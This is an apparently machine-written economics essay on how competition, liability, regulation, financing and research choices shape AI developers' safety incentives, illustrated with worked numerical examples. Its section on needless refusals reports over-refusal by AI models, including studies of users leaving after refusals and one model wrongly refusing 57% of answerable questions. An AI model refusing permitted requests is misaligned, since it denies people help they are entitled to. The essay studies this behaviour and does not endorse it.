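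Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk before a developer will accept it. If r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of developers, π the prize's share of the industry's value and κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, the answer is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term, 0.25% in Gan's example, is the cost of receiving profits a month later. The second, 0.50%, arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The third, 7.5%, is business stealing, because a head start raises one developer's chance of winning only by lowering the others'. A developer acting alone therefore demands a risk reduction of about 8.3% for each month of delay. The three acting together would accept 0.25%, because a shared delay leaves their chances of winning unchanged.

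The business-stealing term does not depend on the size of a catastrophe, so it remains when the stakes are smaller. The shared-danger term depends on one developer's disaster ruining the others, so it shrinks when an accident mainly harms the developer that caused it and people outside the industry. Gan's calculation leaves out harm to those outsiders, so even the jointly chosen speed could be too fast for society. It could also be too slow, because the calculation leaves out the benefits to customers.

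Gan's main figures depend on assuming that racing carries a high chance of catastrophe. In the model, racing developers reach the end of the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. The prize accounts for 65% of this gap in risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize accounts for 44% of the gap. If that chance is below about 11.8%, the model cannot reproduce the amount of research that Gan assumes racing developers do.

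Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. The 7.5% is therefore not a measurement of first-mover advantage. With this value of κ, a developer one year ahead of a single, otherwise equal rival would have a 71% chance of winning, and a developer one month ahead would have a 52% chance. If real leads are only a month or two, the benefit of speed may be much smaller than the model requires.

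Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about restraint by one firm. They told UChicago Harris that a developer that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's example, one developer almost stops its capability research, and its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for such research from 50% to 35%. This reduces the risk by only 27% as much as if all three followed the same limit.

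### When rivals hold back together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

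Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms race if the annual risk of disaster is constant and below 5%.

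If the risk is between 5% and 10% a year, both firms would rather both hold back, but they may still race if each expects the other to. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of its own 20% growth, so it will slow down only to escape an annual risk above 10%. Above that level, permanent racing is no longer stable.

This restraint depends on the assumption that a disaster would ruin both firms. If an accident instead destroyed a tenth of each firm's future profits, the firms would have to expect one every two years before they could both hold back, and more than one a year before racing stopped being stable. An accident that cost them less, or that harmed mainly outsiders, would restrain them even less. Under moderate assumptions, firms still race when the risk is low, but most of the voluntary restraint disappears.

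Secrecy makes restraint harder still. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's AI models only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk an agreement to hold back survives only if AI models become public quickly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, danger rises as teams learn more about each other. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing too, and the threat of that response deters cheating. Teams in the older paper choose their precautions only once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce an agreement.

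Firms can sometimes have reason to delay a release even when the stakes are not catastrophic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that a race to superintelligence changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of losing control is high enough. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is a 10% chance. If it were only as bad as winning is good, the paper's formula would put the threshold at 50%.

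In Choi and colleagues' model, a smaller first-mover advantage has the same effect. The earlier example, with a 10% risk and a private loss of ten periods' profit, is a prisoner's dilemma when the early firm keeps 70% of the market and a stag hunt when it keeps 60%. At 60%, two firms that promised each other to finish testing would have no reason to break the promise if each believed the other. At 70%, they would need a penalty for breaking it. A broken promise would be easier to detect than secret research because a release is public.

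## Competition for customers who want safe products

Firms can also compete by making their products safer. If a travel agency's AI chatbot gives customers wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may have to pay refunds and may lose future sales. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs, so it can cut its prices and take customers from agencies whose chatbots make more mistakes.

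### Businesses that build on the same model

The travel agencies are an example from Tsoy, who analyzes one provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates an access fee with each business separately. Next, each business decides how much further training to pay for. Finally, the businesses decide how much to sell.

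For each unit it sells, a business pays production and accident costs of

a + b/n^β

where n is the total safety training behind its version of the model. The term a covers production and the accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The rest is the cost of preventable accidents, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If β is 1, doubling the training halves this cost. Tsoy bases the formula on research into how models' errors decline as their training data grow.

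Let A be the profit a business gains when its cost per unit falls by one dollar, and λ the price of a unit of training. The business minimises λn + Ab/n^β, which gives

n = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A business therefore trains its model more if lower costs bring it more profit, and part of that profit is taken from its rivals, which is called business stealing. Suppose four agencies sell products with a similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When one agency's costs fall, half of its extra profit comes from business stealing. This share rises to two-thirds at a similarity of 0.8. Agencies that maximised the industry's combined profit would not count this part, so they would pay for less training.

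The table sets the training that maximises combined profit at 100 and assumes that β is 1.

| Amount of training | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the industry's combined profit | 100 | 100 |
| What the agencies choose | 141 | 173 |
| Best for the industry and its customers, leaving out accidents' harm to customers | 150 | 164 |
| Best if preventable accidents also cost customers as much as they cost the agencies | 200 | 221 |

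In both columns, the agencies train their chatbots more than would maximize their joint profit. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also counts what customers gain from their purchases, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to them. By that measure, agencies with very similar products train their chatbots slightly too much. The last row uses an extension of the model that includes this harm, and there the agencies train too little in both columns. Counting harm to outsiders would raise the best amount of training further.

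Adding competitors does not make each product safer. With a similarity of 0.5, going from four agencies to eight cuts each agency's training by about 18%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per sale.

### Why the provider may do too little

Training by the provider helps every business, but the provider collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a batch of the provider's training data costs $1,000, while a batch of an agency's own data costs $10,000 but is more relevant to the agency's customers. 100 provider batches do as much good as 10 agency batches, and 400 do as much good as 20. Each of the four agencies wants the equivalent of 50 of its own batches.

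If the provider pays for 100 batches, it spends $100,000 and saves the agencies a total of $400,000. If it negotiates fees equal to half of that saving, it makes a profit of $100,000. Another 300 batches would cost it $300,000 and save the agencies a further $400,000, but its fees would rise by only $200,000. The provider therefore stops at 100, although the industry would be better off with 400. The agencies would be willing to pay for the extra training as a group, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

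In this example, the provider's choice raises the industry's spending on safety from $1.6 million to $1.7 million but leaves the chatbots equally safe, because each agency buys enough training to reach its target. The provider's choice affects safety directly only if it trains the model so thoroughly that the businesses add no training of their own. The provider may then train the model too little or too much by the joint-profit benchmark, because rivalry between the businesses raises the fees they will pay for a safer model.

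In Tsoy's model, moving liability from the businesses to the provider would not change the total amount of training, because the provider would pass the cost on in higher fees. This result assumes that the businesses can pay for their accidents.

The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice and offensive replies, but leaves out catastrophes and the timing of releases. It assumes that the businesses are alike and that none can use AI to drive the others out of the market. Tsoy argues that adding rival providers would lower the fees without changing the amount of training, but only if customers find it costly to switch. So in this model, safety rises through competition between businesses that use AI, and the model provides much less evidence about competition between developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

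### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A government might require every firm to meet a minimum safety standard. In Tsoy's model, a standard below what firms would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one raises safety unless it is so strict that firms give up on AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make products less safe.

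In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist, such as a company serving hospitals, adapts it. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance. In the simplest example, each firm receives half the revenue, and each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue. Each firm pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost.

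| | No rule | Specialist's product must reach 0.4 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit from safety | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit from safety | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 however safe the developer's model is, so if the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and bring in less revenue. Under the weak rule, the developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4. The developer loses some revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no rule.

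The rule in the last column raises safety and both firms' profits. Each firm would like the other to do more, but neither can trust a promise to do so. A rule that binds both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues also find that a rule for the developer alone never backfires, but a weak rule for specialists can, even when the firms negotiate how to divide the revenue.

Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and their decision to leave out competition and fee bargaining. The more specific reason seems to be how a business responds to safety work the developer has already done. Tsoy's businesses aim for a total level of safety and make up whatever the provider leaves undone, so a weak rule gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount, and makes up for a developer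 that does too little only when the rule requires it. A hospital that keeps training its chatbot until it passes the hospital's own tests behaves as Tsoy assumes, while one that spends a fixed budget on safety, however good the original model, is closer to the specialist.

### Why a monopolist may choose the wrong quality

A developer with no close rivals can still lose customers who decide not to use AI. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that concern about losing these customers can lead a monopolist to supply too little quality or too much. When the monopolist charges everyone the same price, it cares most about customers who are almost indifferent about buying, because their willingness to pay limits the price, but society also benefits when the product improves for customers who would have bought it anyway.

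Suppose a developer sells an AI model to 300 design studios and 100 hospitals. The model is worth $100 a month to each studio and $200 to each hospital, and costs nothing to supply. The developer charges $100, because selling to all 400 customers at that price brings in $40,000 a month, while selling only to hospitals at $200 would bring in $20,000. The developer is considering adding either a backup system that restores deleted files or a strict filter that blocks medical questions along with dangerous ones. The filter reassures the studios but hinders the hospitals' work.

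| Per month | Backup system | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each studio | $5 | $12 |
| Value to each hospital | $50 | −$6 |
| Cost per customer | $10 | $10 |
| Change in the developer's profit | −$2,000 | +$800 |
| Net gain to society | +$2,500 | −$1,000 |

The developer can raise its price only by what the feature is worth to a studio. It therefore rejects the backup system, which would benefit society, and adds the filter, which would not. Spence holds the number of customers fixed in his comparison, so he leaves aside the monopolist's separate incentive to sell too little at too high a price.

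AI developers can reduce this problem by selling different versions. If the hospitals could buy a plan with backups and no strict filter, the developer could charge them separately for the safety they want. This would not help people who are not customers.

### Safety work that also makes products more useful

Some safety work partly pays for itself because it improves the product. An AI agent that understands instructions well is less likely to delete the wrong files and is also worth more to its owner. This gives firms another reason to invest in such work, but it does not necessarily bring their investment closer to the amount that is best for society.

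In the earlier spending example, a firm that bears $100 million of a $500 million loss spends $6.9 million on safety, while the best amount for society is $23.0 million. If each dollar of safety spending also added 50 cents of value to the product, and the firm could charge for all of it, the firm would spend $13.9 million and its chance of an accident would fall from 10% to 5%. But the added value also lowers the net cost of safety to society, so the best amount rises to $30.0 million, which would cut the chance to 1%. The shortfall is still about $16 million. It would disappear if every safety dollar earned back a full dollar from customers, because the firm could then keep adding safety at no net cost.

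Safety work can also make a product less useful. Laufer and colleagues consider both the case where safety and performance help each other and the case where they conflict. In their example, without any rule, the final product's safety is 0.5 if improving safety and performance together costs each firm the same as improving them separately. Safety rises to 1.0 if combining the improvements lowers the cost by an amount equal to their product, and falls to 0.33 if combining them raises the cost by that amount. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training does not reduce usefulness, because developers can include other training data that preserve a model's skills.

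Developers probably have the strongest commercial reason to prevent harm to their own customers. But teaching a model to refuse requests for malicious software does little for an honest accountant, and may annoy one if it also refuses a harmless question about computer security.

### Needless refusals

Complaints that AI models are too cautious are common, and a developer that earns little from each answer can have good reason to refuse too often. Suppose one request in 1,000 of a certain kind comes from a criminal who would use the answer to do $2,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2 per request, while the answer is worth about $5 to an honest user. The developer earns one cent per answer and bears a tenth of the harm, or 20 cents per request, so it will refuse, even though answering would leave society about $3 better off per request on average.

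The risk of losing customers can correct excessive refusal. If each refusal has a 2% chance of driving away a customer worth $20, refusing costs the developer another 40 cents, which is enough to make it answer. The same risk can also lead the developer to answer requests it should refuse. If the customer is worth $50, the developer will answer requests with expected harm of up to about $10, twice what the answer is worth.

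Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public collections of conversations to estimate how refusals affect users, comparing nearly identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparing users whose requests were refused with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. For one model, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for this.

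These results mostly concern older models on research platforms, and they do not show that the refusals were unnecessary. In one case, 78% of the messages users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. A developer that reduces refusals to retain users may therefore retain some that it would be better off losing.

Users also seem to give a model little credit for caution when it refuses to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They also did not consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied if refusals were rare, but not if they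 were frequent. Nahar and colleagues report that users in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also preferred a refusal with an explanation to a blunt one, but liked getting an answer best.

A developer that cares only about satisfaction may therefore let its model guess. However, a model that avoids guessing may refuse questions it should answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the fewest false answers when it did answer, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

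### What customers will pay for

Recent studies of what customers will pay for mostly concern privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each participant made six choices between hypothetical plans that differed in price and privacy. The choices implied that users would pay, on average, $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of the training data. For highly sensitive tasks, the estimate for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

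People may be less willing to pay when they have to spend real money. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed consumers who use AI assistants. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Part of the gap may be due to ignorance, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on their conversations. Those who knew had taken more steps to protect themselves, and this knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did. The survey did not cover businesses.

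Trust does not translate directly into market share either. Among users who ranked both assistants, 59% rated Claude more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but only 7% of all users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. People may trust an assistant for reasons unrelated to safety, and many of the users had never used Claude. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more often willing to pay for an AI agent, but their level of trust did not predict how much they would pay.

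In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with small real-money stakes. The 610 participants could let an AI system personalise a purchase, at the risk of a data leak that would raise the price of a later purchase. They then bid for a label that would identify a safe system in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, or 30 cents, to someone who cared only about money. Participants who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6.

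Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for proof of safety. But participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would also have averaged 15. Bids were about the same when the risk was a random surcharge with no privacy leak, so they don't show that participants placed a special value on privacy.

The same experiment gives clearer evidence that vague risks put customers off. When participants knew that the risk was 30%, about half used the AI system, whether they faced a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, the system attracted 34% of those who had to share details such as age and income, compared with 56% of those who faced the surcharge. A developer that can credibly state how likely its risks are may therefore win customers even without reducing those risks.

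None of these studies measures what customers pay for a model that is less likely to make a costly mistake or help a criminal. Anthropic says safety attracts business customers, but there is a lack of good public data on purchases, so it is hard to separate the effect of safety from the effects of performance and price. A business that pays more for a reliable agent may be paying for fewer mistakes, better work or both.

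## Why firms may choose riskier projects than society would

Customers who pay extra for a reliable AI agent give its developer a reason to test it more, but they have much less influence over what the developer works on next. The developer could refine its current agent or pursue an untested design that might turn out far better or might fail and do damage. Even if it spends the right amount on precautions for the untested design, choosing that design may still be a mistake.

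A research project can be worth pursuing even when its outcome is very uncertain. Most research fails, but society can tolerate many failures because everyone can use a single method that works. The concern is that firms may take risks for different reasons than society would.

### A prize for the best product

Suppose two firms compete for a market that pays 10 to whichever has the better product. If their products are equally good, they split the 10. A safe project yields a product of quality 10, measured in the same units. A risky project yields a product of quality 12 with probability 0.6. Otherwise it yields nothing and causes harm of 5, of which the firm bears 1.

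| What the firms choose | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First risky, second safe | 5.6 | 4 | 9.2 |
| Both risky | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

If the first firm switches to the risky project, it has a 60% chance of winning the whole market and a 40% chance of paying 1, so its expected payoff is 6 − 0.4 = 5.6. If the project succeeds, society gets a product of quality 12. If it fails, society still has the second firm's product, of quality 10, but suffers a harm of 5. Society's expected value is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 9.2.

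The switch improves the best available product by 1.2 on average but causes expected harm of 2. The firm switches anyway because it takes an extra 1 from its rival (business stealing) and bears only 0.4 of the harm. Better precautions would make the project worthwhile for society only if they cut the harm from a failure below 3.

If the first firm chooses a risky project, the second does better by staying safe. If both projects are risky and independent, each firm has a 24% chance of succeeding alone and a 36% chance of sharing the market, and its expected payoff is 3.8 after paying for its failures. If the second firm stays safe, its expected payoff is 4, because it wins whenever the first firm fails. The market therefore ends up with one risky project and one safe one.

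Liability changes how many firms take the risky project. If a firm were liable for less than 0.5 of the 5 in harm from a failure, both firms would take it, and if it were liable for more than 2.5, neither would. These thresholds assume the prize stays at 10. If the winner could charge for the extra quality and earn 12, the first firm would expect 5.2 from the risky project even if it paid for the full harm, so it would still switch and society would still be worse off.

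### When the market is biased towards risk

Economists have compared the research projects that competing firms choose with the ones that would be best for society, mostly in models where failed research harms nobody. Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about the odds of success and the rewards.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) assumes that the better of two firms receives the whole value of its discovery and the other receives nothing. The firms' payoffs then add up to the value to society. A gamble that lowers the rival's expected payoff is therefore worth more to the firm than to society, and a gamble that raises the rival's expected payoff is worth less.

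In the paper's illustration, a rival's product will have a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The firm can choose a project with the same range or one with a wider range, from 3 to 6. The table shows the payoffs for these two projects and for a third, a long shot. All three have an average quality of 4.5.

| Firm's project | Firm's payoff | Rival's payoff | Value to society |
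|---|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 5 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 4.89 |
| 10% chance of 45, otherwise 0 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 8.55 |

Society gains from the wider range because it can use the better of the two products. But the firm gains slightly more, 0.28 compared with 0.22, because a result above 5 beats the rival's best possible result. If the wider range cost an extra 0.25, the firm would pay for it and society would be worse off.

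By contrast, the firm gains less than society from the long shot (2.17 compared with 3.88) because the project usually fails and leaves the rival with the whole market. If the project cost an extra 3, the firm would turn it down even though society would benefit.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much risk if very good results are not too rare. Roughly, the condition is that when a result's quality rises by 1%, its likelihood falls by less than 1%. Their proof does not cover the long shot because the rival has no chance of a quality above 5.

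The shape of the odds matters in other models too. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, study a patent race in which only the first inventor is paid. They find that if invention times are symmetric, so that finishing a year early is as likely as finishing a year late, the market never takes less risk than society would like and may take more. This result doesn't cover lopsided gambles like the long shot. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find more generally that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk society would choose depends on how lopsided the odds are (their skewness).

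Unlike much of this work, Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, concludes that competing firms take too little risk in a simple contest to invent new products. Cabral's explanation is that research is worth more to society than to the firm, and that the size of this gap varies.

These results suggest that AI developers are more likely to take too much risk when they seek a narrow lead over a rival than when they attempt a major breakthrough. A developer that rushes out an unfamiliar design to beat a rival's test scores may take most of the rival's customers while improving the best available product only slightly. But none of the four models includes harm to outsiders. Such harm makes any risky project less valuable to society, so a firm that looks too cautious in these models can in fact be taking too much risk.

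### When imitators collect the gains

A firm may also avoid risky research because it expects others to profit from its success. In the example with a prize of 10, suppose the second firm could copy a successful product and reduce the winner's profit to 8. The risky project would then be worth 4.4 to the first firm, which would choose the safe project instead. That choice is good for society when a failure causes harm of 5. But if a failure caused harm of only 2, the risky project would be worth 10.4 to society, and the firm would still reject it.

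Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, review the evidence on how much value inventors fail to capture. New ideas inspire later inventions that no patent covers. But firms also waste money racing each other and stealing customers with small improvements. According to one estimate they review, the return to society from research is at least twice the return to the firm, even after allowing for these effects.

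This is strong evidence that firms do too little research on average, but weaker evidence about the kind of research they choose. Imitation makes a firm favour cautious projects only if bold ones are easier to copy or create more value for others. The averages also cover the whole economy and may not hold for AI, where a model that helped criminals could have a high return to its developer and a low one to society.

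Bryan and Williams also describe Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms avoid risky research because they cannot insure it. An insurer can't see how hard researchers are trying, so full insurance would leave the researchers little reason to succeed. This argument is weaker for large AI developers, which can spread their risk over many projects, but a single training run can cost enough to make even a large company cautious.

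### Leaders, laggards and newcomers

How much risk a firm will take also depends on its position in the race. Suppose a laggard's safe product has a quality of 8 and the leader's has 10. The laggard wins nothing with its safe product, so it would accept a project with only a 10% chance of reaching 12. Its expected gain of 1, from a 10% chance of winning 10, slightly exceeds its expected loss of 0.9, from a 90% chance of paying 1. Society would lose 4.3 on average, because success would improve the best product by only 2 and failure would cause harm of 5. The leader already has the market and would gain nothing by taking the risk.

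*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which firms that are behind take more risk than leaders in a race with no fixed end. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) finds the same pattern among patient competitors who are far enough ahead or behind. If AI developers behave this way, a regulator that watches only the leading company will miss the firms with the most reason to gamble. The effect should be weaker where a company that comes second can still earn a good profit, since it then has something to lose.

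Newcomers have their own reason to take risks, because they pay to enter a market only if their project succeeds. *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects* (Färnstrand Damsgaard, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2017) compares a project that earns 10 for certain with one that earns 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. An established firm is indifferent between them. An entrepreneur who must spend 1 to enter the market expects 9 from the certain project and 9.5 from the risky one.

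Yet they find that entrepreneurs still take too little risk if the products are similar. A safer project succeeds more often, so it takes profit from the established firm more often, and the entrepreneur ignores that loss. Business stealing therefore makes the entrepreneur too cautious. In Dasgupta and Maskin's illustration, it makes firms too bold because they steal business by gambling on a better result rather than by succeeding more often.

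Their model also implies that when a government pays an entrepreneur's research costs, the entrepreneur does more research, but the research is no more or less risky. When the government helps with the cost of entering the market, the entrepreneur chooses safer projects.

### When everyone works on the same thing

Competing firms can also choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two developers use the same method to build an AI agent, so there is a 50% chance that both succeed and a 50% chance that both fail. Success is worth 10, which they share, so each expects 2.5. One of them could switch to an unrelated method with a 30% chance of success. This would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 65%, which is worth 1.5 to society. But the firm that switched would expect only 2.25, while its rival would gain 1.75 because it would more often have the market to itself.

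Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competing firms choose overly similar projects under fairly broad conditions. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee find that neither firms nor society has an inherent preference for similar or different projects. The disagreement seems to come from Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that unusual methods cost more. Firms would choose different projects whenever society would if doing so cost nothing extra, but they will not pay enough for a difference that mainly helps their rivals.

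Similar methods are a particular concern in AI because they may share flaws. In Choi and colleagues' model, similar designs make a race to release more likely, and Dasgupta and Maskin's result gives a reason developers might have similar designs.

Firms may crowd into the same problems as well as the same methods. Suppose two research teams can each choose between a problem worth 2 and a problem worth 1. A team working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two teams working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance of solving it between them. The expected value to society is 1.125 if the teams split up and 1 if both work on the better problem. But a team expects 0.5 from sharing the better problem and only 0.375 from working alone on the other, so both choose the better problem.

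In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) use a model of this kind to explain why too many researchers enter "hot" fields, where the expected return is highest. The result holds if each extra researcher adds proportionally less as a field fills up. In one version, the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the market's. The loss can be much larger if researchers move on to new problems after each discovery, because firms then solve the best problems too soon and keep paying to move researchers. Patents don't correct this because they reward solutions but give nobody a right to an unsolved problem.

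A popular field may consist of easy problems with modest rewards, so it isn't necessarily risky. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, but are also drawn to difficult ones if they can keep more of the value. Which projects firms favor depends on how much of each project's value they can charge for.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) shows how having more competitors can push firms toward easier projects. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6, but each loses half its value once the other exists. The total value is therefore 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 11 if the treatment is. Suppose the treatment is twice as quick to develop and the firms are patient. By the paper's formula, two firms would both start with the vaccine. If four firms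 were working on the vaccine, each would do better by switching to the treatment, because it would have little chance of winning the vaccine race and only a small share in whatever was invented second.

They estimated the size of this distortion from drug companies' projects in the first half of 2020. The best outcome for society would have had 74% more firms working on Covid-19 vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Even if companies had earned the full value of their inventions, 10.2% of the vaccine gap would have remained. Racing therefore explained only a small part of the gap, which arose mostly because vaccines were worth far more to society than to their makers.

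An AI developer faces a similar choice between adding a chatbot feature this month and spending three years on a design whose reasoning people can check. The second project is riskier commercially but safer for the public, and it may attract too little work if many developers compete. Bryan and colleagues suggest subsidising such research, promising in advance to buy its results, or letting competitors work on it together. Mergers can sometimes help too. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, find that a merger shifts investment away from the most profitable project. This benefits consumers if firms keep a larger share of that project's value than of the alternative's.

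### Debt, venture capital and government rescue

How a company raises money can also affect which projects it chooses. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, explained why borrowing may lead shareholders to favour excessive risk. Suppose a company owes lenders $80 million and can choose between a safe project that leaves it with $100 million and a risky one that is equally likely to leave it with $150 million or $30 million.

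| Expected value, in millions of dollars | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 90 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 35 |
| Lenders | 80 | 55 |

The risky project destroys $10 million of value on average, but shareholders prefer it because they keep the gains above $80 million and lenders bear most of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting. Without the debt, shareholders would choose the safe project. A company too poor to pay its accident victims has a similar incentive, but potential victims, unlike lenders, cannot negotiate protection in advance. Lenders can charge more interest, lend for shorter periods, or write conditions into the loan that let them intervene when the company weakens.

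These protections seem to matter in practice. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) used changes in debt burdens caused by outside events, and found that companies near financial distress took less risk, especially if they had bank loans, short-term debt and strict loan conditions. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found that moderately distressed industrial companies moved into riskier, less valuable lines of business after a hurricane. Highly distressed companies did not, because they had broken their loan conditions and their lenders had taken more control. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* (Danielova, Sarkar and Hong) found that companies' operations became riskier after they issued debt, even after adjusting for industry changes. Companies therefore seem to shift risk when they have a reason to and their lenders cannot stop them.

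The theory fits the best-funded AI developers poorly. Anthropic's large cash reserves give its shareholders a great deal to lose from a failed gamble. But its commitments to spend on computing power are even larger, equal to about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and commitments it cannot cancel work much like debt. If revenue keeps growing quickly, these commitments will have little effect on its choice of projects. If growth stalls, shareholders may come to prefer a gamble that could earn enough to meet them over a cautious plan that could not. How much shareholders' preferences matter also depends on who controls the votes.

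A developer with a rich parent company, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind, has less reason to shift risk onto lenders. An AI accident could damage the parent's other valuable businesses, and it would be hard to leave lenders with the loss. However, a parent can keep funding a project long after an outside lender would have stopped. The risk-shifting argument best fits a smaller company that borrows heavily to buy chips or build data centres and then finds that its models earn less than expected.

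Venture investors have a different reason to like risky projects. Suppose a start-up can choose between a plan that makes it worth $50 million for certain and one that has a 6% chance of making it worth $1 billion but otherwise leaves it worthless. The founders may prefer the first plan because most of their wealth is in one company. An investor who owns shares in 100 start-ups will prefer the second, which is worth $60 million on average.

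If failure hurts only the investors, this preference benefits society because it offsets the caution that Arrow worried about. But if each failure also causes $20 million of harm to outsiders that the company never pays for, the bold plan is worth only about $41 million to society. The investors still prefer it because they cannot lose more than they put in.

The manager of a venture fund may want even more risk than its investors do. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund keeps a fifth of any profit and bears none of the losses. Investments that are certain to return $110 million earn the manager $2 million. Investments with a 30% chance of returning $300 million, and otherwise only $10 million, earn the manager $12 million on average, even though the fund loses $3 million on average. A manager who hopes to raise another fund has a reason to avoid such investments.

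This describes AI start-ups better than it does the largest developers. An investor in a company with billions of dollars in revenue can lose their entire stake in a disaster. But if most of the company's share price depends on hopes of a breakthrough, shareholders may also see a cautious strategy as a large loss.

Lenders may have no reason to be careful if they expect a government rescue. In the debt example, the risky project would cost lenders an expected $25 million. If they believe the government will repay them, they have no reason to charge more or restrict the company, so taxpayers bear the expected loss. This holds even if shareholders would lose everything in the rescue, because the company has already benefited from cheap loans with few conditions.

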